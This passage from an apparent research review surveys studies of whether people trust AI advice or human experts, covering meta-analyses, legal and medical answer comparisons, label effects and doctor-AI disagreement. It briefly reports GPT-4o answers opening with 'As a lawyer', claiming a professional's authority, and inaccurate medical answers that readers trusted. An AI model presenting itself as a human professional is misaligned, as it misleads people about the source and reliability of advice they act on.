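People who missed the error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning. The comparison is limited because the researchers could not assign people to notice errors, and those who already distrusted AI may have been quicker to report one. But the finding is consistent with Dijkstra's result, and it suggests that people won't trust a system less just because it is often wrong.

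People also notice some kinds of error more than others. Participants noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common fault. If people mostly notice the rarer faults, a system will look more reliable to them than it is. The chatbot that names the blood-pressure pill as the cause might be skipping a step in this way if it doesn't ask whether the patient has recently had a cold.

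### Watching generative AI fail

The 2015 experiments used statistical models that produced one number at a time. In recent experiments with generative AI, or simulations of it, visible errors also reduced reliance, but the reaction was milder.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high, so it was best to bid what the chance was worth to them. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

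These bids fell by less than the errors warranted. If the tool's success rate stayed at 90%, 70% or 50%, a try would be worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25 on average. The value of a try fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants bid well below the value of the good tool and fairly close to the value of the bad one. They had to write their own prompts at this stage, so some may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Average bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more.

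In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use a simulated AI assistant for three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence. The rule treats a person's starting belief as if it came from some number of earlier answers. Someone who expects 70% accuracy, as firmly as if they had seen eight answers, should lower the estimate by 70/9, or about 8 points, after one wrong answer. To measure how firmly each participant held the starting belief, the researchers asked what they would think after one right answer and after one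 wrong one. On average, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required.

This is under-reaction, which differs from the view that people abandon a machine after a mistake or two. However, neither experiment asked people to make a final choice between the AI and a human. A small fall in trust could still have changed that choice, as it did in 2015. Jones and colleagues did include human advisors and gave feedback after each conversation, and people still trusted the LLMs more, as the previous section described.

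Outside such experiments, people may lose trust in a chatbot but keep using it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people's experience with false statements from LLMs, 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust, but only two said they had reduced their use. One reported becoming "a bit suspicious" but using ChatGPT no less than before. Some had not known that LLMs make things up and seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. These are self-reports, so they are weak evidence of whether people checked answers more carefully afterwards.

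When a professional works with an AI system, people may not connect an error with the AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compared reactions to an expert who succeeded or failed while working with AI. Failure lowered trust in the expert on all three measures but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, patients could lose trust in a doctor who passes on a chatbot's mistake but still trust the chatbot.

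### How long the loss lasts and how far it spreads

The experiments with feedback mostly measured trust within a single session, so it is unclear whether people would still be wary a week later. The closest measurements come from a small study of robots on construction tasks, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025). Its 30 participants rated their trust at 76.5 out of 100 after the robot succeeded and 57.0 after it failed. The robot then apologised and showed a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. After a failure and an apology in a second task, trust settled at 61.0, just below its starting level. An apology can evidently restore some trust without better performance, at least for a short time. In the study of LLM hallucinations, by contrast, some people who already knew about the problem described a gradual decline in trust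 over time.

There is better evidence that trust carries over from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues set the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for questions about pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. For every 10 points higher people rated the assistant at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They treat starting afresh with each task as the rational response, which is debatable, since someone who doesn't know how an assistant works could reasonably take success at one task as some evidence about another. Biswas and colleagues also cite earlier research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

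Carrying over beliefs about an AI from one task to another can make people too trusting as well as too wary. Someone who finishes the picture questions believing the assistant is 85% accurate would be expected to start the grammar task with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who believes it is 35% accurate. The assistant gets only 30% of the grammar answers right, but in the experiment, feedback after each answer could gradually correct the estimate. Chatbot users can often check a recipe or a line of code by trying it, but they can't check a diagnosis that way, and a good record on recipes and code may raise their trust in the diagnosis too.

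## The view that preference depends on the task

Someone who trusts a chatbot with recipes and code may still want a doctor for a cough. Researchers who think preference depends on the task expect people's preferences to vary like this. They did in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, where participants responded more to AI advice on paintings and less to AI advice on sarcasm. One experiment can cover only a few tasks, so the main evidence for this view comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

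### Two conditions for preferring AI

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies compared people's reactions to AI and to humans in 93 contexts, such as diagnosing cancer or interviewing job applicants. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task needs no personalisation, meaning attention to an individual's circumstances. If either condition fails, people prefer a human.

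Predicting a product's sales and dating a painting meet both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films do not, because people want personal treatment, even though AI does these tasks at least as well as humans. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personalisation, but AI has not yet been shown to do it well. How personal a task seems can also depend on a person's role in it. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal sorting, while applicants see their own CVs as very personal. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), co-author Jackson Lu says people want personalisation because they want to see themselves as unique, and they feel an AI system cannot recognise their uniqueness however much data it has.

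To test the idea, Qin and colleagues had coders rate how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalisation the task needed. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* describes the procedure for two additional ratings, of how analytical and how emotional each context was. Thirteen coders independently scored each of the 93 contexts from 1 to 6, in random order. They mostly agreed, so the researchers used their average scores.

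The original studies used many different scales, so researchers convert each result into a common unit, Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary. Suppose people's trust ratings out of 7 average 5.0 for a doctor and 4.7 for an AI system, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d = −0.3/1.5 = −0.2, and the minus sign means people favour the human. In *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) also convert d into a probability, Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the chance that a randomly chosen response to the AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human. For a d of −0.2 it is 44%, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

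In contexts that met both conditions, Qin and colleagues found an average d of 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of 58%. In all other contexts, the average was −0.50, or 36%. The supplement divides those other contexts into three groups. The figures below leave out eight outliers. The last column gives the range in which four out of five new results of each kind should fall.

| How coders saw the task | Average d | Expected range |
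|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, little need for personalisation | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalisation needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI not more capable, little need for personalisation | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |
| AI not more capable, personalisation needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |

Either objection alone seems to be enough to make people prefer the human, and adding the second seems to have no further effect. A need for personalisation lowers d by 0.70 when AI seems capable, and a lack of capability lowers it by 0.74 when the task is impersonal. If these effects added up, d would be about −1.17 when both objections applied, but the observed figure is −0.36. The same pattern appeared when the researchers divided the contexts at the median ratings, and when they dropped studies of below-median quality.

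The additional ratings help to rule out the simpler explanation that people favour AI whenever a task calls for logic. People did not favour AI on analytical tasks with little need for personalisation (d = −0.20). The ratings also help to separate personalisation from emotion, because when AI seemed more capable, people were roughly neutral about using it on both emotional and unemotional tasks.

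The capability condition is close to a truism, since we would expect people to prefer whichever source they think is better. The personalisation condition is more interesting because it implies that people will turn down an AI system they believe is more capable. But the direct test of this comes from contexts where AI seems more capable and the task is personal, and that is the smallest of the four groups, with 27 results from 14 samples.

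### A slight aversion on average

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, a slight aversion to AI. Li and colleagues found a similar average, −0.15. Zehnle and colleagues' average is a poor guide to any particular case. According to their full results, published online under the heading *Descriptive Statistics*, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI.

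| Type of comparison | Average d | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| **Name given to the AI** | | |
| Robot | −0.83 | 13 |
| Algorithm | −0.24 | 215 |
| Assistant | −0.22 | 98 |
| System | −0.17 | 102 |
| **Domain** | | |
| Transportation | −0.80 | 7 |
| Legal and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 | 60 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | 81 |
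| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| **Human alternative** | | |
| Expert | −0.27 | 355 |
| Non-expert | 0.01 | 83 |

The name made little difference, except for "robot". The robot figure rests on only 13 results, and Qin and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that people appreciated AI more when it took the form of a physical robot. The two findings may concern different tasks. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant robots as an example of robots that people like, and most diners would feel differently about a robot waiter than about a robot driver.

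The domain mattered more, although not quite as Qin and colleagues' account would suggest. Medical diagnosis is one of their main examples of a task where people resist AI, yet the estimate for healthcare was no worse than that for the average domain and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for entertainment, which includes personal choices such as films, was almost the same. But "healthcare" is a broad heading and may include administrative tasks as well as diagnosis. Zehnle and colleagues also found no reliable difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26), so a simple division between facts and matters of taste doesn't explain the results either.

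Whether a study compared AI with experts or non-experts largely explains why earlier studies disagreed. On average, people preferred experts to AI but had no preference between AI and non-experts. Four-fifths of the results involved an expert, so the overall average of −0.21 partly reflects which comparisons researchers chose. With equal numbers of each kind, the average would have been about −0.13. The difference between experts and non-experts also fits Logg and colleagues' results, which came from comparisons with peers.

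Even this division is coarse. It groups the participant's own judgement with that of other non-experts, although Logg and colleagues' participants were much more willing to bet on the statistical model over a stranger's judgement than over their own. Qin and colleagues' account has a similar gap, because it is based on whether people think AI is more capable than "humans" as a single group. The patient with the cough could easily think a chatbot knows more about blood-pressure pills than a neighbour but less than a cardiologist.

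People also accept AI less when it has more autonomy. Where its autonomy was extensive, d was −0.28, compared with −0.05 where it was limited. Li and colleagues likewise found that people accepted AI less when it carried out actions than when it gave advice, a difference of 0.34 after they adjusted for other features of the studies. Most of the results in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis (351 of 440) involved extensive autonomy. A chatbot has less autonomy when a patient reads its answer and then decides whether to take a pill, so the overall average probably exaggerates how reluctant such a patient would be.

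### How the studies measured preference

The preference for the human also depended on study design. It was twice as large when the same people judged both the AI and the human (d = −0.38) as when different people judged each (d = −0.19). Seeing the two side by side may remind people of what they like about the human. The patient, who has heard from both the chatbot and the doctor, is also comparing them side by side.

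Zehnle and colleagues argue that aversion to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it, and that it shrinks in more realistic studies. The individual comparisons only weakly support this. Aversion was smaller when participants had real incentives (−0.16, versus −0.22 without) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14, versus −0.23), but either difference could be due to chance. Aversion was slightly larger in field settings (−0.25, versus −0.21).

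Only 67 of the 440 results measured actual behaviour, and only 21 came from field studies. Most of the rest recorded what people thought or felt about an AI system, often after reading a short description of it. People responded more negatively when asked about their feelings (−0.31) than when asked to judge competence or performance (−0.11). Ratings and behaviour often differ, so the pooled averages are a poor guide to whether someone would follow a particular piece of advice.

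### Perceived and actual capability

Information about how well an AI system performs changes how people react to it. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, d was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when it was equally good and −0.11 when it was better. Li and colleagues estimate that presenting an AI as more capable than humans raises acceptance by 0.48, or about 13 percentage points on their probability scale. But people in Zehnle and colleagues' data did not clearly prefer the AI even when it was better, which fits the claim that capability alone is not enough.

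In 275 of the 440 results, participants were not told how well the AI performed relative to the human, so they had to rely on what they already believed about AI. These beliefs can be far too optimistic, as they were in Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions experiment. Perceived capability can therefore predict whom people will trust even when that trust is misplaced.

Qin and colleagues' ratings also come from coders rather than from the participants. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, and a coder rating a study from 2005 may think AI more capable than the study's participants did. Some contexts could therefore be in the wrong group.

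Zehnle and colleagues tested a version of the personalisation condition using features of the AI itself. When the AI showed that it could recognise what was unique about a person, d was −0.13, compared with −0.24 when it did not. Co-author Ana Valenzuela, in Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, expects people to respond more positively to any AI that signals this ability. The difference between the two results fits that expectation but is too small to rule out chance.

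### Changes over time

If people judge AI by how capable they think it is, they should view it more favourably as it improves and its reputation spreads. They should come to prefer AI for impersonal tasks but still prefer humans for personal ones. Zehnle and colleagues report results by publication date, which allows a partial test of these predictions.

| Year of publication | All responses | Judgements of competence | Feelings | Behavioural responses |
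|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the last period, most of the aversion had gone. Judgements of AI's competence improved steadily and reached neutral, but people still felt slightly more negative about AI than about humans and tended to choose the human. We would expect roughly this pattern if AI's reputation for competence had risen but some people still wanted a human for other reasons. The early figures are uncertain because only 43 results date from before 2015, and the figures for feelings show no steady trend.

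Li and colleagues also found that acceptance of AI rose by about 0.02 a year, after accounting for the type of AI, the task and how acceptance was measured. Over ten years this adds up to 0.2, about as much as the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' data. However, Li and colleagues' model did not include whether the human alternative was an expert or a peer. If newer studies compared AI with peers more often, acceptance would appear to rise even if people's attitudes had not changed.

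Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with high internet use and education levels, where people have presumably had more contact with AI. They also found more appreciation of AI in countries with low unemployment. Lu's explanation is that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. If so, attitudes could worsen again in a weak job market even as the technology improves.

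The figures by year do not separate personal tasks from impersonal ones, so they do not show that people have become more willing to use AI for personal tasks. They also provide little evidence about chatbots. Esade reports that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but the newest articles in the analysis date from 2023, and researchers probably ran many of those experiments before ChatGPT existed. Newer experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Maier and colleagues found favourable views of LLMs, which suggests that the rise has continued, although the human advisors in those experiments were not professionals.

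Chatbots may also change which tasks people see as needing a human. A patient can tell a chatbot about their medication, cough and recent cold, and get an answer that refers to all three. This can give an impression of personal attention, which an algorithm that classifies scans does not. If that impression is strong enough, the patient could lose their reason for preferring a doctor, even if the chatbot has become no better at diagnosing coughs.

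## Lay choices between AI and human experts

The patient with the cough has to choose between a chatbot and a doctor. Zehnle and colleagues' results for expert alternatives suggest that most people would favour the doctor. But many of the studies they pooled described an AI system without showing participants any advice it had written. With LLMs, researchers can show people two full answers to the same kind of question, one from a professional and one from a model, without saying who wrote which. In these comparisons, the preference for the professional disappears and sometimes reverses.

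### Legal advice from lawyers and an LLM

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with a total of 288 people living in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit legal advice forum. Three lawyers, each specializing in one of these fields, answered the questions without seeing GPT-4o's answers. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by lawyers and nine by GPT-4o, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. All participants knew that the answers came from both sources, but only one group saw the source of each answer.

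| Group | LLM's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |

When the source was hidden, people in both experiments were more willing to act on the LLM's advice than on the lawyers', although the gap was only about half as large in the second. When the source was shown, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The group that saw the labels rated the LLM slightly higher than the other group did and the lawyers 0.56 higher, so the gap narrowed mainly because the lawyers' ratings rose. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. The evidence that labels changed the gap is weak, since the data are only about 1.6 times as likely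 if labels had an effect as if they had none.

The two sets of answers differed in ways that could have affected the ratings. The LLM's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but harder to read. On Lix, a readability index on which 50 is "difficult" and 60 "very difficult", the LLM averaged 72 and the lawyers 57. Participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but the researchers couldn't test this because they chose not to match the texts. The lawyers were also unpaid and working in an unfamiliar format, since they rarely give clients one-paragraph answers, and the researchers cut introductory text from some of their replies.

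In the first two experiments, three of the LLM's 18 answers had openings such as "As a lawyer", so the LLM was sometimes claiming a professional's authority while its label was hidden. The researchers removed these openings before the third experiment. The openings are unlikely to explain the whole preference. To produce it alone, the three answers would have had to gain between 1.6 and 2.9 points each, on a scale where the average was already above 7.

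In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to come from an LLM or a lawyer. Given one answer of each kind, the average participant would rate the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some participants in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected that an answer came from the LLM and preferred it anyway.

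Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so these results can't show whether the preference was a mistake. In some cases the choice clearly mattered. One question came from a homeowner whose council had rejected a planned metal fence and insisted on basic timber. The LLM recommended complying. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that restrictions on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas and listed buildings. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed the LLM could have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

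### Medical answers, accurate and inaccurate

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) checked the accuracy of AI medical answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 patient questions, with doctors' replies, from the online health platform HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

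The researchers selected 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. They rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

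In the second experiment, participants imagined they were the patient and rated answers without knowing the source.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid (%) | 81 | 95 | 87 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
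| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' on the first four measures. The inaccurate ones were reliably ahead only on ease of understanding. For willingness to follow the advice and to seek medical attention, the differences between the three kinds of answer could be due to chance. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the project, describes a "high tendency" to follow potentially harmful advice. That is fair for a score of 3.85 out of 5, but people were about as willing to follow the doctors' advice. The worrying result is that readers didn't rate the inaccurate answers below the doctors'.

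"Low accuracy" also covers answers that weren't clearly wrong. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes" fell into this group. The physicians who sorted the answers knew an AI had written them, which may have made them stricter. When six other physicians rated answers from AI and from doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers might therefore have passed a blind review, and trusting those would not have been a mistake.

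The doctors' answers were quick forum replies, and some were hard to follow. One, about taping fingers to prevent injury, had several typing errors and a confusing opening sentence. In a consultation, the patient can ask what the doctor means. The experiment shows that an LLM can compete with a doctor's hurried written reply, which is a much easier test than competing with a consultation.

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4o from 2024, and current models are far more capable. Following a current model's advice is probably a mistake less often than GPT-3's accuracy figures suggest. But lay readers already liked the older models' answers at least as much as the professionals', so they seem unlikely to prefer a similar forum reply or one-paragraph legal summary from a human now. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because those models can still make things up.

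### The same advice under a doctor's name

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) measured the effect of the label alone in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* by keeping the text the same and changing its stated source. Their two studies had 2,280 participants, who read four exchanges in which a patient asked about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a physician had edited and checked them. Participants read that the replies came from a physician, an AI, or an AI with a physician's involvement.

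In the first study, people rated the advice as less reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less empathetic (by 0.27) when they thought it came from an AI rather than a physician. On the probability scale from the previous section, a random reader of the "physician" version would rate it as more reliable than a random reader of the "AI" version about 58% of the time. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand. In the second study, with a representative UK sample, the results were similar, and people were also less willing to follow the advice if AI was involved (by at least 0.31 standard deviations).

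In the first study, people rated advice from an AI no higher when they knew a physician had also been involved. They seem to have reacted to any mention of AI, though a patient might reasonably regard an answer checked by a physician as safer.

The second study also offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. About as many people saved it when the platform was an AI chatbot (18.5%) as when it was staffed by physicians (19.3%). Ratings and behaviour again differed, although saving a link is a much smaller step than following medical advice. The researchers excluded 137 people who misremembered the source, so the label effects apply to people who had noticed the label. In ordinary use, many people may overlook a small notice that an AI wrote the text.

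People seem to prefer a doctor much more strongly when they have no advice to read. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 people in German-speaking countries to imagine visiting a health centre with symptoms of unknown origin. Each participant read 12 descriptions of seeing a doctor, a doctor who used an AI system, or a chatbot alone, across four medical fields. They trusted the doctor most and the chatbot least, and their intention to follow the treatment had the same order. The doctor with AI did worst in psychiatry, where Riedl and colleagues think patients may feel that the system draws the doctor's attention away from them.

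The type of advisor explained 44% of the variance in trust in that study. This figure leaves out stable differences between people, such as being trusting in general, so it can't be compared directly with results from studies where each person sees only one version. Participants also judged all three options repeatedly, a design that tends to increase the preference for humans. The data date from 2022, and ChatGPT only appeared at the end of that year, so few participants can have had much experience with a chatbot that answers medical questions well.

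Recent surveys still find a strong preference for doctors. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), 62.8% of 524 respondents said that, for a complex diagnosis, they would most trust a doctor relying only on their own expertise. Another 26.7% chose a doctor who uses AI to confirm their own diagnosis, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor reviews. These answers concern a general policy, and people may react differently to a particular piece of advice on their screen.

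### How the two sources are described

Studies from before LLMs also found a preference for professionals. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, compared how earlier studies had described their advisors. Promberger and Baron (2006) found that people favoured a physician over a computer program. Önkal and colleagues (2009) found that people favoured a financial expert over a statistical model, even though the study described both in matching terms, as making good predictions of stock prices. In studies that found the opposite, such as those by Logg and colleagues, the human advisors were mostly other participants.

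People don't always prefer the human with a professional title, though. Hou and Jung also list an experiment by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred a computer system with a 95% success rate to "Dr. Jones", who had a 75% success rate. In most of Bigman and Gray's other studies, which gave no success rates, people preferred humans.

Hou and Jung directly tested how descriptions of an adviser affect people's reliance on its advice. Participants estimated quantities, such as how many of 100 people would find one of two paintings more creative, then revised their estimates after seeing advice. The advice was always the participant's first estimate plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, whatever its supposed source. In the first experiment, the AI and the human, a fellow worker on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, were both described as having outscored most participants in an earlier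 study. People gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second experiment, the human source was described as a group of experts in art education and creativity, and the algorithm as merely combining several workers' answers. This time people gave more weight to the experts' advice (0.58) than to the algorithm's (0.45).

A third experiment compared six descriptions.

| Source | Description | Weight on advice |
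|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | Years of experience | 0.69 |
| AI | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.61 |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 0.51 |
| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| Worker | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.41 |

Humans and machines had about the same influence when averaged over the three descriptions of each (0.52 and 0.56). But the weights varied more for humans (0.41 to 0.69) than for machines (0.51 to 0.61). A researcher could therefore find appreciation by comparing the AI with the worker, or aversion by comparing the algorithm with the experts. The comparison between experts and a capable AI, which is closest to the patient's choice, was inconclusive.

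These numbers are less reliable than they look. Many participants failed attention checks or gave erratic answers, and the researchers kept data from only 47 of 120 people in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They set the exclusion rules in advance, but the remaining participants may not be typical. In the third experiment, only the experts' advantage over the worker and over the random person remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

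Participants also rated each source's expertise, and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in influence in the first two experiments. If influence depends on perceived expertise, the label "doctor" signals competence, and patients will give it less weight once they have other evidence, such as a success rate. A chatbot's answer may provide such evidence if the patient finds it knowledgeable.

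### Preferring the AI's text and the professional's name

People can prefer what an LLM writes and still prefer to get their advice from a doctor. The first is a content effect in favour of AI, and the second is a label effect against it. Suppose the two simply add up:

AI's advantage with the source shown = content effect + label effect

In Schneiders and colleagues' first experiment, the LLM's advantage was 0.49 with the source hidden and 0.12 with it shown, a label effect of about −0.37. Participants who didn't see the source could sometimes guess it, so the 0.49 may not reflect content alone, but their guesses were too inaccurate for this to matter much.

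The medical studies suggest that the content and label effects are similar in size. With the source hidden, the LLM's advantage (the content effect) was about 0.4 standard deviations of people's ratings in Schneiders and colleagues' first experiment and 0.2 in their second. Reis and colleagues' label effects were around 0.3 in the other direction. The comparison is rough because it mixes legal and medical advice and different questions, but it explains why studies with real texts and true labels can find almost no preference, and why researchers can report a bias towards AI or against it depending on whether they vary the text or the label.

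Shekar and colleagues' third experiment came closest to separating the two effects, because it showed all three kinds of answer under labels attributing them to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted accurate AI answers more under the doctor label than under the other two. The doctor label had no detectable effect for inaccurate AI answers, so the effects may not simply add together. With only about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

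Patients could realistically receive accurate AI-written answers under a doctor's name. Shekar and colleagues note that several US health systems, including Stanford Health Care, have begun using LLMs to answer patients' messages. A clinic that sends such answers under a doctor's name would benefit from both the text and the name, but Reis and colleagues' results suggest that it would lose some trust if it disclosed the AI's part. Clinics therefore have a reason not to mention the AI, and patients who don't know about it can't consider it when deciding how carefully to check an answer.

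The content of advice may affect lay people's trust more than whether it comes from AI or a human expert. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice modestly more credible when they thought it came from a licensed nurse rather than AI. Whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger effect, for both sources. For example, a patient who is already suspicious of a new pill may believe a chatbot because its advice fits that suspicion.

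### When the AI and the professional disagree

Participants in the experiments on legal and medical answers read and rated one answer to each question, without knowing that the other source had said something different. The patient with the cough has two conflicting answers and can act on only one. Experiments that put people in this position are hard to find, even among those from 2025 and 2026. *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and Banerjee) studied the problem for investment advice, but focused on how users' existing attitudes and willingness to take risks affect whom they intend to follow.

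In the Penn State experiment that Tutella describes, some participants saw a doctor and an AI disagree, but none had to choose between them. Participants had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy would suit them. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed. Disagreement raised the doubts described earlier about Dr. Alex, while agreement made the recommendation seem more credible.

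These effects appeared only when participants perceived the doctor as more human-like. Both advisors were chatbots, so the experiment tested how people react when a seemingly human professional and an AI disagree. Disagreement increased the sense of medical uncertainty, especially among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. Participants who doubted the doctor did not necessarily side with the AI, and could have left the session unsure about both.

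Madanay and colleagues asked 1,606 US adults to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer screening scan. Participants chose between a repeat scan in six months, which suited a low risk of cancer, and a more detailed scan immediately, which suited a medium risk. Some got only a radiologist's advice, while others also saw an AI's reading.

| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Followed the radiologist (%) | Chose the immediate scan (%) |
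|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 63.0 | 37.0 |
| Wait | Wait | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| Wait | Scan now | 47.9 | 52.1 |
| Scan now | Wait | 64.5 | 64.5 |

When a radiologist alone advised waiting, 37% of participants still chose an immediate scan. That share rose by about 15 percentage points, to just over half, when an AI advised an immediate scan, and didn't change when the AI agreed with the radiologist. Because many participants chose the scan even without the AI's advice, choosing it doesn't show that a participant trusted the AI more than the radiologist.

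The last two rows allow a fairer comparison of the two sources. In both, one source reported a 9 mm nodule and advised an immediate scan, while the other reported a 7 mm nodule and advised waiting. The rows differ only in which source was the radiologist and which was the AI. If people had given the two equal weight, the share choosing the immediate scan would have been about the same in both rows, but it was 12 points higher when the radiologist recommended it. Across the two groups, 56% of participants sided with the radiologist and 44% with the AI, a much smaller gap than the survey answers about trusting doctors would suggest.

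Participants rated the radiologist lower when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, giving an average of 6.82 out of 10, compared with 7.45 when there was no AI. There was no such drop when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI. On treatment in general, 40% of participants said they usually prefer to take action and do everything possible, while only 19% leaned the other way. Fear of missing a cancer probably led participants to favour the AI when it recommended more testing, and an AI that advised against a scan would not have had this advantage.

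People may be more cautious when following the AI means accepting treatment. In the focus groups reported in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), all but three participants would have chosen a radiology practice that uses AI for a suspected serious neurological disease, as long as radiologists remained responsible for the diagnosis. But if the AI found something that needed treatment, only one participant spoke of trusting its diagnosis and going ahead with the treatment. Participants wanted an independent medical assessment, particularly when their physician doubted the AI.

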